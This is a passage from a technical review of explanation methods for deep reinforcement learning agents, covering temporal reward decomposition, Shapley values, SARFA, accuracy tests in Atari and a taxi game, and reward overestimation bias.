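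The weights also limit what the maps can show. Each channel has one weight for the whole screen, and the channels are the same whichever reward the map explains, so maps for a near and a distant reward combine the same channels with different weights. Towers and colleagues take these channels from the first convolutional layer, whose filters each respond to a small patch of the screen. If a ball and the corner of a brick excite those filters in the same proportions, the ratio between their scores is the same in every map where those scores are nonzero, however differently the later layers use them.

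### Perturbation

Greydanus and colleagues blur the screen around one place and measure the change in the output. With *I* as the original screen, *B* as a blurred copy and *M* as a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen place and fades to 0 around it, the altered screen is

$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+B\odot M$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. They computed scores for the value estimate and for the policy, at every fifth pixel to save time. The same score for one predicted reward is half its squared change,

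$$S^{(i)}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(q_i(s,a)-q_i(s',a)\big)^2$$

where *s′* is the state with the altered screen. Their agent received one frame at a time and had a memory, so they blurred only the latest frame. A deep Q-network receives four stacked frames, and blurring just the latest would leave a ball visible in the other three.

Because of the squaring, the scores for individual steps can add up to more or less than the score for the Q-value. If blurring an obstacle moves a predicted reward of 0.5 from step 5 to step 3, each of these steps gets a score of 0.125, but the Q-value hardly changes, so its score is close to zero. If blurring instead lowers each of 40 entries by 0.01, their scores add up to 0.002, while the score for the Q-value is 0.08.

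Without the square, the difference $q_i(s,a)-q_i(s',a)$ is additive over time, and its sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method by Iyer and colleagues that takes the same difference between whole Q-values.

Altering one feature at a time can still miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose a network predicts a reward if either of two frames shows the ball, and both do. Blurring either frame alone doesn't change the prediction, so both frames get a score of zero, although the prediction depends entirely on the two together.

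### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with duplicates by considering every combination of features. For *n* features, let *v*(*C*) be the prediction when only the features in the set *C* are known. The score of feature *f* is

$$\phi_f(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq \mathcal F\setminus\{f\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{f\})-v(C)\big]$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of all features. The same number comes from revealing the features one by one in a random order, noting how much the prediction changes when *f* appears, and averaging over all orders. In the example with two frames, each frame gets half of the credit, because whichever comes first makes all the difference.

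Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, set out the axioms that together are satisfied only by this formula. Two of them apply directly to reward vectors. Linearity means that a feature's score for a sum of predictions is the sum of its scores for the individual predictions, so Shapley values are additive over time. Efficiency means that the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the prediction with every feature known and the prediction with none known. In a table of features against time steps, each feature's scores therefore add up to its score for the Q-value, and the scores at each step add up to the difference between the predicted reward and its average.

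An example in Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, shows what the split over time can add. An agent moves on a small grid where every move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10. Two of the squares are two moves from the goal and two are one move away, the best action is always to go north, and the agent is equally likely to be on any of the four. The features are its coordinates, *x* and *y*. From a far square, the Q-value of going north is 8, against an average of 8.5. The *y* coordinate gets the whole difference of −0.5, because it alone determines the distance. Beechey and colleagues stop at the Q-value, but the rewards are simple enough to split by hand:

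| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from a far square | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| Rewards from a near square | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Average over the four squares | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Shapley value of *y* on a far square | −5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The total is small because two large effects nearly cancel. Being on a far square delays reaching the goal by one step, which lowers the predicted reward for the first step by 5 points and raises it for the second by 4.5.

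These scores measure departures from an average. If a network predicted the same reward for step 3 in every state, no feature would get any credit for it. They also depend on how the method fills in the unknown features. Beechey and colleagues mostly average over the states that share the known values, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

$$v_i(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[q_i(S,a)\,\middle|\,S_C=s_C\right]$$

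This conditional approach uses only states that can occur, but it can assign importance to a feature that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a network outputs its first input, and its second input always equals the first. If both are 1, and 0 and 1 are equally common, the average output is 0.5, and the conditional approach gives each input a score of 0.25. The marginal approach draws the unknown values independently of the known ones. It gives the first input 0.5 and the second 0, which matches how the network calculates its output, but in a game it may produce screens that could never appear. Beechey and colleagues consider the network's response to such screens uninterpretable, and add that features with no effect on the output are rare in practice. Additivity over time holds under either approach, as long as every entry uses the same one.

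The number of combinations doubles with each feature, so dividing the screen into a 7 by 7 grid of patches gives 2<sup>49</sup>, or about 560 trillion. One can instead estimate the scores from a sample of combinations. A TRD network helps because a single pass produces all the entries. If every entry uses the same sample, the estimates for the entries add up exactly to the estimate for the Q-value, even though each one is noisy.

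Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one network to predict the output when some features are missing and a second to predict the Shapley values. They then divide any shortfall equally among the features so that the scores for each output add up to the right total. If separate networks were trained this way for each future step, their scores would still only approximately agree with the scores for the Q-value.

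### Putting maps on the same scale

To compare a near reward with a distant one, Towers and colleagues show a normalised Grad-CAM map for each in a *Breakout* example, along with the normalised difference. Normalising a map usually means dividing it by its own highest value. Here is what that would do to two invented maps:

| | Ball | Bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the near reward | 0.50 | 0.10 |
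| Score for the distant reward | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Distant minus near | −0.49 | −0.08 |
| Near, normalised | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Distant, normalised | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distant minus near, normalised | −0.50 | +0.80 |

The normalised difference shows the bricks as much more important for the distant reward, even though their influence has fallen to a fifth of what it was, because they have become more important relative to the ball. This relative change can be useful to know, but a red area on such a map doesn't mean that the feature affects the distant prediction more strongly. Dividing every map by the same number avoids this confusion and preserves additivity, but the maps for distant rewards may then be too faint to read.

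| Score for one predicted reward | Additive over time? |
|---|---|
| Gradient with its sign | Yes |
| Size of the gradient | No |
| Grad-CAM before the cut-off at zero | Yes |
| Grad-CAM after the cut-off | No |
| Change after blurring, with its sign | Yes |
| Half the squared change after blurring | No |
| Shapley value | Yes, with the same rule for unknown features at every step |
| Any of these after separate normalisation | No |

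### The effect of changing one action

The action effect compares the reward vectors of two actions in the same state, entry by entry:

$$d_i(s;a,b)=q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,b),\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{N}d_i(s;a,b)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$$

Summing the elements of each vector gives the second equation. The action effect therefore divides the agent's whole preference for *a* over *b* among the future steps, as long as it includes the tail element.

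For the drone with *N* = 5, the effect of going down rather than up is

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −2.44 | 0.27 |
| Undiscounted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The −3 is the value of the last coin minus the value of the chest. The undiscounted differences add up to zero, so the action effect shows that the choice depends only on the discount factor.

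Ruggeri and colleagues likewise suggest subtracting the expected outcomes of two actions to answer a contrastive question. Their method, TPD, predicts undiscounted outcomes, so each difference must be multiplied by γ<sup>h</sup> to show how much it counts toward the choice. The differences also leave out anything that happens beyond the horizon.

Both methods return to the agent's usual policy after the one changed action, so their results can differ quite a lot from a comparison of two plans. Suppose each coin were worth 2 points and the drone could turn round. Going down would have a Q-value of 7.05. If the drone went up once, its policy would turn it back at the next square, because the coins would still be worth more than the chest. The reward vector for going up would then contain the same four coins two steps later, and no chest. The undiscounted action effect would be 0, 2, 2, 0, 0,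 −2, −2, which readers would misinterpret if they took "up" to mean the route to the chest.

A similar rise and fall appears in the *Seaquest* example of Towers and colleagues, where the agent either fires or waits. The action effect there measures the result of delaying a shot by about one step, so it can't show what would happen if the agent stopped firing.

Kim and colleagues object to this restriction to a single step. Their system can hold an alternative action for a chosen period, or replace the policy with a simple rule such as switching a pump on and off, and then simulate the results. TPD could also compare two plans, without a simulator, because it is defined for any fixed policy. However, each alternative plan would need its own set of trained predictors.

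### Predicting a reward and choosing an action

A feature can strongly influence a predicted reward and still have no influence on the choice of action. Suppose an agent can go left or right. On the next step it will collect a bonus of 0.8 whichever way it goes, and there is also a coin worth 0.2 on one side. Let *x* be 1 if the bonus is there and 0 if it isn't, and let *z* be 1 if the coin is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The predicted rewards for that step are

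$$q(\text{left})=0.8x+0.2z,\qquad q(\text{right})=0.8x+0.2(1-z)$$

At present there is a bonus and the coin is on the left.

| | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction now | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Without the bonus | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| With the coin on the right | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Influence of the bonus | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Influence of the coin's position | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

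A saliency map for going left would show the bonus as four times as important as the coin's position. Yet the agent would go left with or without the bonus, and moving the coin would reverse its choice. The map correctly explains the predicted reward, but it would mislead anyone who took it to explain why the agent goes left.

The remedy is to attribute the action effect instead of the prediction for one action. For signed gradients, signed perturbation differences and Shapley values, no new calculation is necessary, because

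$$A_f(d_i)=A_f\big(q_i(s,a)\big)-A_f\big(q_i(s,b)\big)$$

In the example, the bonus gets 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction has to come before the cut-off, because subtracting one finished map from another generally doesn't give the map of the difference.

The agent chooses the action with the highest total predicted reward, so a feature's influence on the choice is the sum of its scores for the action effect over all steps, including the tail element. A large score at one step may cancel with opposite scores at other steps. If the agent has more than two actions, the action effect also depends on which alternative the chosen action is compared with, and different alternatives can make different features important.

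Even this remedy explains how strongly the agent prefers an action, which isn't quite the same as explaining its choice. On Beechey and colleagues' grid, going north is better than going south by 1 point on a far square and 2 points on a near one, assuming an agent that moves off the edge stays where it is. The *y* coordinate therefore gets a score for this difference, even though the agent goes north everywhere. Finding out whether a feature could change the choice requires altering it and checking which action then has the highest Q-value.

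### SARFA

Puri and colleagues developed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to find the features that matter for the chosen action, *â*. In their example, the chess engine Stockfish, playing White, makes a bishop move that traps the opponent's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but methods based on the change in value highlight it because removing it from the board makes every white move much worse.

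SARFA first converts the Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

Here the sum runs over all the actions *b*, and *s′* is the state after the removal of one feature. If the removal changes all the Q-values by the same amount, Δp is zero. Puri and colleagues call this part specificity. For the second part, relevance, they calculate the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measure how much the removal changes them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

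$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)},\qquad S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

*K* is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as that standing changes. The final score, *S*, is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δp, so it is low if either is low.

In the example with the bonus and the coin, treating the one-step predictions as Q-values gives the bonus a score of 0. Moving the coin lowers the softmax probability of going left from 0.55 to 0.45, which gives the coin a score of 0.18. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the agent would behave identically, but the coin's score would rise to 0.86. SARFA scores therefore depend on the scale of the rewards, so they are hard to compare between games. The formula also needs an extra rule for features whose removal makes the chosen action more attractive, because Δp is then negative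 and the denominator can reach zero.

A more basic objection to SARFA's relevance term is that it discounts features that matter only because they count against an alternative move. In the chess position, removing a black pawn leaves the value of the chosen move unchanged and makes another bishop move better. Puri and colleagues conclude that the pawn is irrelevant to the chosen move. But the pawn is a large part of why Stockfish didn't make the other move, and attributing the difference between the two Q-values would give it a high score.

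The relevance term can lower the score of a feature that supports the chosen move. With Δp = 0.7, a feature scores 0.82 if removing it leaves the relative standing of the other moves unchanged, but 0.58 if removing it changes their relative standing enough to give a divergence of 1.

SARFA isn't additive over time because it combines exponentials and a ratio. One could replace the Q-values with single entries of the reward vector, but the chosen action may not have the highest predicted reward at that step, so the scores would no longer be about the agent's choice.

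### Explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that Shapley values can explain. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes an action. An outcome is the return the agent actually gets, and explaining it means measuring how that return would change if the agent had to act without knowing a feature. A prediction is an estimate of the return, and explaining it means hiding features from the predictor while the agent's behaviour stays the same. Their 2023 paper criticises earlier studies that applied Shapley values to value functions or policies without working out which of the three they were explaining.

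Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs. The first sign gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles), and the second sign says left and 2 miles. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. Both roads from the first junction are equally long, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map. At the first junction, the Shapley values are

| What the scores explain | Direction | Distance |
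|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of turning right) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign leads the vehicle to turn right, which does not change its return. It also shows that the vehicle is at the earlier junction, where the expected return is slightly below average.

A feature can also matter for the outcome but not for the prediction. In a noughts-and-crosses position where an agent must block its opponent's line, every square scores zero for the prediction, because every game against this opponent is a draw with best play. The two squares that form the threat score highest for the outcome.

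All the scores for single entries of a reward vector explain predictions. Neither Towers and colleagues nor Beechey and colleagues split an explanation of outcomes by time, but the reward vectors make it possible. Let $\pi_C(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it knows only the features in *C*. If it never returns to exactly the same state, the reward predicted for step *i* is

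$$v_i(C)=\sum_a \pi_C(a\mid s)\,q_i(s,a)$$

because the reward vectors already assume that the agent returns to its usual policy after the first action. At the second junction, turning left earns 9 points and turning right loses 1. Without the sign, the vehicle would choose at random and expect 4 points, the same figure that Beechey and colleagues give.

Revealing a feature shifts probability from some actions to others, so the resulting change in $v_i$ is a weighted sum of action effects. A feature can therefore get credit for the outcome at step *i* only if it changes how likely the agent is to take certain actions and those actions differ in the reward predicted for that step. With a trained network, these outcomes would be the network's predictions, including any errors in the reward vectors.

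## Experiments on the accuracy of the predicted rewards

If a network predicts a reward at the wrong time step, an attribution for that step explains a reward the agent won't receive then. Towers and colleagues tested whether retrained agents play as well as the originals and have similar Q-values. Only Ruggeri and colleagues checked predictions for individual time steps, by comparing TPD's predictions with exact answers in a small taxi game.

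### Retraining Atari agents with a teacher

Towers and colleagues trained their TRD agents using open-source deep Q-networks that could already play the games, rather than training them from scratch. The existing networks were teachers for new networks with TRD outputs, the students. The training procedure was QDagger, which Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* to reuse the computation that went into an existing agent. QDagger combines Q-learning with Dagger, an imitation method in which the learner acts and a teacher indicates what it would have done in the states the learner reaches.

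1. In the offline phase, the student doesn't play. It trains for one million steps on a replay buffer of one million transitions from the teacher.
2. In the online phase, the student plays the game for four million steps and learns from its own experience.
3. In both phases, a distillation loss rewards the student for preferring the same actions as the teacher.

With the element-wise TRD loss as its first term, the full loss is

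$$L=L_{\text{TRD}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[-\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

where $\pi_T$ and π are the teacher's and the student's Q-values, converted into shares as in SARFA. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign and would train the student to disagree with the teacher, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

The distillation term, like a loss on the total, contains no information about timing. Its gradient is $\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_T(a\mid s)$ for every entry of an action's vector. If the teacher gives an action a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.5, the term pushes up all of that action's entries equally, including those for steps on which no reward is possible. The TRD loss counteracts this, but the distillation gradient disappears only if the two policies agree or λ falls to zero. Agarwal and colleagues designed QDagger to wean the student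 off the teacher. Towers and colleagues describe λ as the ratio of the teacher's average reward to the student's, which, taken literally, would settle near 1 once the student caught up.

They trained students on *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, with three repeats of every setting. Towers lists the settings in his thesis:

- *N* = 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, with *w* = 1
- *w* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with *N* = 5
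- a fixed reach of 24 steps, from 24 entries of one step to 4 entries of six

Each run took about seven hours on one graphics processor. At regular intervals, the researchers evaluated the student on the same ten random seeds and divided its score by the teacher's. They then took the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. Students in all three sweeps approached the teacher's score. With the reach fixed at 24 steps, students with smaller groups did better during the offline phase, but the difference disappeared online. Towers and colleagues were surprised to find no sign that larger values of *N* needed more training.

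They give final scores for one setting, *N* = 25 and *w* = 1, from a single training seed:

| Game | Teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 386.9 | 399.0 | +3% |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,324.0 | 1,444.0 | +9% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2,433.0 | 2,756.0 | +13% |

They describe these as scores "with clipped rewards", but the clipping must refer only to the training, because the Atari version of *Breakout* has 216 bricks and a clipped score could not reach 399. The table reports one seed and no measure of spread, so it can't show whether the students are really better than their teachers, but it makes a large loss of skill unlikely. The explanations in the paper come from agents with *N* = 40, which is beyond the range of the sweeps, and the paper gives no scores for those agents.

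Training ran at 248 steps per second, about 10 per cent slower than the ordinary deep Q-network's 274. Part of the slowdown comes from running the teacher alongside the student, which is unnecessary once training ends.

Towers had feared that bootstrapping so many linked outputs from one another would make training unstable. He believes the offline phase prevented this, but the experiments include no comparison without QDagger. They show that TRD can be added to an agent that already plays well, but not whether a TRD agent can learn a game from scratch.

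### Does the student explain the teacher?

Towers and colleagues also measured the mean squared error between the student's and the teacher's Q-values, averaged over the three games. They report that every setting came close to the teacher, and that *w* = 1 was important for this. They plot the error on a logarithmic scale and don't state a final value. *w* = 1 should have this advantage if grouping steps biases the targets towards old or random actions, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

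The scores and Q-value errors don't measure whether the student predicts rewards at the right times. If the entries for different time steps were shuffled in every vector of a trained student, every chart of its future rewards would be wrong. But the sums would stay the same, so the agent would choose the same actions, get the same scores and have the same error against the teacher. The element-wise loss gives a good reason to expect sensible timing, but Towers and colleagues never compare individual entries with the rewards the agent actually receives.

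The results also don't show whether the vectors explain the original agent's decisions or only the student's. Towers argues that because the student has similar Q-values and scores, it can either replace the original agent or serve as its explainer. Replacing the agent is straightforward, because the vectors then come from the agent that acts. Using the student to explain the original agent needs more evidence, because two *Breakout* agents can both score 390 points while making different moves. And if the students' higher scores are real, the students have learned to play differently from their teachers.

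Similar Q-values are better evidence than similar scores, but the differences that decide an action can be tiny. Suppose every Q-value in a state is near 5, and waiting one step lowers the value by 1 per cent, or 0.05. A mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, twice the difference between the actions. Unless the errors are about the same for every action, the student could easily choose a different action from the teacher. Towers and colleagues don't report how often the two networks choose the same action in states the teacher visits, which would be a more direct measure.

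Even if the student agreed perfectly with the teacher, it could rely on different parts of the screen. Signed gradients allow a partial check because they are additive over time. One can add up the student's gradients for all the entries, including the tail element, to get a map of its Q-value and compare it with the teacher's. A mismatch would show that the student's maps can't stand in for the teacher's. A match would be encouraging, but the individual maps would remain unchecked because the teacher has no separate outputs for future steps.

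TPD avoids the substitution, and in a small enough environment one can calculate exactly what its predictions should be.

### Exact answers in a taxi game

Ruggeri and colleagues added fuel and traffic to a standard test problem in which a taxi on a grid picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. Traffic leaves the taxi stuck on 10 per cent of attempted moves, but every attempt uses one unit of fuel. Each refuelling action adds two units, up to a maximum of 20. The taxi earns 10 points for a pick-up and 20 for a drop-off. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for an invalid move or for running out of fuel. The passenger, the fuel station and the destination always start in the same places, so the state consists only of the taxi's position, its fuel level and whether the passenger is on board. On the usual five-by-five grid, there are about a thousand states.

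They trained a near-optimal agent with Q-learning for 500,000 steps, using a table rather than a neural network. They then trained a set of predictors for each of six events: drop-off, pick-up, refuelling, failure, traffic and a successful move. Each set was trained for five million steps, and the predictors covered 30 steps. They calculated the probability that the episode had already ended as one minus the sum of the six event probabilities.

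One example compares two states that differ only in fuel. With 10 units, the agent will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it refuels first, between steps 4 and 12, and drops the passenger off between steps 23 and 29. Even with 10 units, the agent may refuel, because it turns towards the station if it meets traffic early on.

A rough calculation supports this threshold. The direct trip takes eight successful moves. If the taxi never changes its plan, with 10 units of fuel it fails if it gets stuck three times, which has a probability of about 7 per cent. With 9 units it fails if it gets stuck twice, and the probability is about 23 per cent. At 100 points per failure, the expected penalties are about 7 and 23 points. Refuelling delays the drop-off by roughly 14 steps and loses about a point per step, so it is worthwhile with 9 units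 but not with 10.

In another state, the agent moves south, and the researchers ask why it didn't move east. After moving south, it will most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7 without refuelling, but it has about a 50 per cent chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The trip needs six moves, so if the taxi has exactly six units of fuel, a single traffic jam will leave it without enough to finish. The probability of at least one jam in six moves is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent figure.

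Moving east leads to the fuel station first. Ruggeri and colleagues find that the failure penalty favours south at step 5 but that this advantage disappears one step later, so the two routes carry a similar risk at slightly different times. South is better because the passenger arrives sooner and the taxi drives less. Two large spikes that nearly cancel would dominate a chart of the difference at each step, so the running total of the differences is more informative here.

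### Average and maximum errors

To measure accuracy, Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities by dynamic programming. This uses the same step-by-step recursion as the learned predictors, but with the game's known transition probabilities in place of samples. They compared the two for states that came up in 10,000 episodes, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The average results are:

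| Event | Mean squared error, chosen actions | Mean squared error, other actions | Maximum error, chosen actions | Maximum error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.000186 | 0.000110 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.000103 | 0.000092 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.000045 | 0.000160 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Failure | 0.000004 | 0.000007 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.000246 | 0.000242 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
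| Successful move | 0.000491 | 0.000586 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

They conclude that the predictions are accurate for all actions and that the explanations are therefore reliable. The mean squared errors are small, but most of the numbers being predicted are close to zero, which makes a small average easy to achieve. For example, a drop-off ends the episode, so its probabilities over the 30 steps can't add up to more than 1. If they were 0.2 on each of five steps and zero on the rest, a predictor that always answered zero would miss the drop-off entirely and still have a mean squared error of only 0.0067. The trained predictors do far better, so they have clearly learned something. But an average of 0.0001 would also result if one state in a hundred had a single entry wrong by 0.55 and everything else were exact.

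The failure row shows how misleading the average can be. It has by far the smallest mean squared errors, probably because failure is rare, but its maximum error for actions the agent didn't choose is 0.34. The agent loses 100 points for each failure, so the expected reward at that step would be wrong by 34 points, more than a pick-up and a drop-off are worth together. An error this large in the comparison of south and east could reverse the explanation, although the table doesn't show in which states the largest errors occur.

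The settings help to explain the errors. Ruggeri and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.1 for the predictors, while their convergence proof requires rates that shrink over time. At a constant rate of 0.1, the latest observation always has a weight of 10 per cent, so the estimates never settle. For an event with a probability of 0.1, such as traffic on the next move, the variance of the estimate levels off at

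$$\frac{0.1}{2-0.1}\times 0.1\times 0.9\approx 0.0047$$

Averaged over 30 steps, this one entry contributes about 0.00016 to the mean squared error, roughly two thirds of the mean squared error for traffic. Smaller learning rates late in training would probably have reduced this contribution.

The largest errors may be for moves that the predictors were trained on only once or twice in five million steps. All estimates start at zero, and a move succeeds with a probability of 0.9. The estimate is only 0.1 after one successful attempt and 0.19 after two, which leaves errors of 0.80 and 0.71. These are close to the maximum error of 0.78 in the table.

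Ruggeri and colleagues observed that most errors were underestimates, with no noticeable overestimates, and they too blame the initial zeros. Each horizon learns from the one before it, so a value that is still too low holds back all the later ones. The missing probability ends up in the remainder, which they label "terminated/unknown" for this reason. (Their table hints at an exception. For chosen actions, traffic and successful moves have the same maximum error, with the same spread between runs. This would happen if the largest error came on the first step of a move, where exactly one of the two must occur. Underestimating one there would mean overestimating the other.)

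Underestimation is a particular problem for contrastive questions because the alternative action usually has less data, so its rewards and penalties both look less likely than they are. An alternative that leads to a drop-off will seem worse than it is, and one that leads to failure will seem safer.

Because the experiment used a table rather than a neural network, data about one state could neither distort nor improve the predictions for another. Ruggeri and colleagues leave continuous problems, such as optimising a radio network, to future work. Dynamic programming wouldn't help with these problems, and an Atari game also has far too many states for it.

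### Comparing predictions with recorded futures

When exact answers aren't available, one can compare predictions with the outcomes of runs the predictor hasn't seen. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) does this for two agents that control computer networks. One chooses the quality of a video stream, and the other sets how fast a sender transmits data. The method splits the Q-value by reward component, not by time. The components are picture quality, changes in quality and stalling for video, and throughput, latency and loss for data transmission.

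CrystalBox trains a separate neural network on complete simulated runs, without bootstrapping. Some runs follow the agent's policy from the start, and others begin with an exploratory action, so the neural network also learns about actions the agent would not choose. The simulations replay recorded computer network conditions, called traces. Patel and colleagues ran the agents on traces they had kept out of training and measured the distance between the predicted and actual return for each component. They call this fidelity, but it measures accuracy against the actual rewards, not whether an explanation is faithful to the agent's own neural network.

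*CrystalBox* compares its predictions with those from two ways of simulating the future on demand. One picks a training trace at random, and the other picks one from a cluster of traces similar to recent conditions. CrystalBox had the lowest errors for all six components, for both chosen and unchosen actions. It also made its predictions in under 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250. The paper reports the errors only as plotted distributions, with all returns scaled to between 0 and 1. The extended version of *CrystalBox* (2023) also plots errors for video streaming across all traces, where the methods differ less but rank in the same order.

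This kind of test can rank methods, but the size of the error is hard to interpret because the test compares a Q-value, which is an average over possible futures, with the one future recorded in a trace. If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even the perfect prediction, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25 every time. Without an estimate of this unavoidable error, readers can't tell how much of the total error comes from the predictor.

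A second test is better suited to rare events. Patel and colleagues set thresholds for large drops in performance and checked whether the predictions would have raised an alarm. CrystalBox detected most long stalls in video playback with few false alarms. The simulations missed all of these stalls. They were better at detecting large changes in quality, but with more false alarms. A similar test for the taxi would measure how often the predictors warn of a failure when one is likely, which the mean squared error can't show.

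Patel and colleagues also tried training the agent and the predictor together. Giving the predictor's loss more weight made the agent worse without improving the predictions. A TRD agent chooses its actions from the predictions themselves, whereas here the agent and the predictor had separate aims, which may explain why the TRD results seem to conflict with this one. Patel and colleagues add that training on complete runs suits these problems because rewards arrive at every step, and they expect it to be harder where rewards are sparse. Most Atari games are closer to the sparse case.

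### Overestimated rewards

Deep Q-networks are known to overestimate rewards because the Q-learning target takes the maximum over estimated action values. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The larger estimate is 1.1 in three cases out of four and 0.9 in the fourth, so it averages 1.05, even though each estimate is right on average. The bias grows with the number of actions. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated value back to earlier states, where taking the maximum inflates it again.

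*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compares the values that deep Q-networks predicted in six Atari games with the discounted rewards that the trained agents earned. The predictions were consistently too high, and in two games they were so high that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale. In those two games, scores fell as the predicted values rose. To reduce this overestimation, the paper proposes Double DQN, which chooses the best next action with the main network but takes that action's value from the target network, so the second network is less likely to repeat the first one's error.

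The target network is a delayed copy of the main one, so their errors remain related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) finds that Double DQN still overestimates. Training two value functions that learn from each other reduced the overestimation further and gave better results than Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games.

All these measurements are of whole Q-values. TRD's targets use the same kind of maximum, so its vectors should also be biased, though probably by different amounts in different entries. The first entry doesn't bootstrap, so it has no bias from the maximum. Each later entry is affected by one more choice of the action that looks best. The tail element is trained partly on its own predictions, so the number of choices that affect it has no limit.

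A simple model shows how uneven the result can be. Suppose that choosing the best-looking action adds the same small bias *b* to every entry of the chosen vector, in every state of an endless game. The bias $\beta_i$ in each trained entry is then

$$\beta_0=0,\qquad \beta_i=\gamma(\beta_{i-1}+b),\qquad \beta_N=\frac{\gamma(\beta_{N-1}+2b)}{1-\gamma}$$

where the middle formula is for the entries before the tail. With γ = 0.99, *N* = 40 and *b* = 0.001, the last dated entry is too high by 0.03 and the tail element by 3.4. The Q-value is too high by 4.1 in total, and 83 per cent of that is in the tail. In a real network the noisier entries would take a larger share of the bias, and games end, so the numbers are only illustrative. But they show that the predictions for the next 40 steps could be nearly right while the Q-value is badly wrong.

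A student's agreement with its teacher isn't evidence that the predicted rewards are accurate. If the teacher overestimates its rewards, a student with similar Q-values does too, and a student with more accurate predictions would have a larger error when compared with the teacher.

TPD's predictors don't have this bias, because the agent's fixed policy, not the predictors' own estimates, determines the next action. This fits the taxi results, where the errors were mostly in the opposite direction.

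### A calibration test for single time steps

Reward vectors need a test that compares each entry with the rewards that arrive. An Atari emulator makes this practical because a program can save the state of a game and return to it as often as necessary. The test would work as follows:

1. Save the game at a range of moments, together with the last four frames that form the network's input, and record the reward vector of every action.
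2. Restore a saved game, force one action, and then let the agent follow its usual policy.
3. Record the reward at each of the next *N* steps, and the discounted sum of everything after that.
4. Repeat this many times with different random seeds, for every action, and average the results.

For *M* rollouts, the error in a dated entry is

$$e_i(s,a)=q_i(s,a)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\gamma^i R^{(m)}_{t+i}$$

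and the error in the tail element is the same with the discounted sum from the third step. The rollouts must match the training. They need the same reward clipping, and if training treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode, the rollouts must stop there too, or the tail will seem too low. They also need some source of randomness, or every repeat will be identical. Many Atari experiments, including those of Nagarajan and colleagues, use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent picked.

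The dated entries take fairly little compute to test. In a game with four actions, 100 rollouts of 40 steps for each action take 16,000 steps per saved state. At the 248 steps per second that Towers and colleagues report for training, 1,000 saved states would take about 18 hours, and playing without learning should be faster. The tail element takes more compute to test, because with γ = 0.99 a reward keeps over 1 per cent of its weight for about 460 steps.

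The results should be reported separately for chosen and unchosen actions, and for near and distant steps. A single average would have the same weakness as in the taxi experiment, since most steps in most games bring no reward. A useful chart would group predictions of similar size and show how often a reward followed. If the predictions are calibrated, a reward will follow about 30 per cent of those near 0.3. The test should also check whether the vectors predict rewards better than a network that predicts the game's average reward at every step, because such a network would be perfectly calibrated but give no information about when rewards come.

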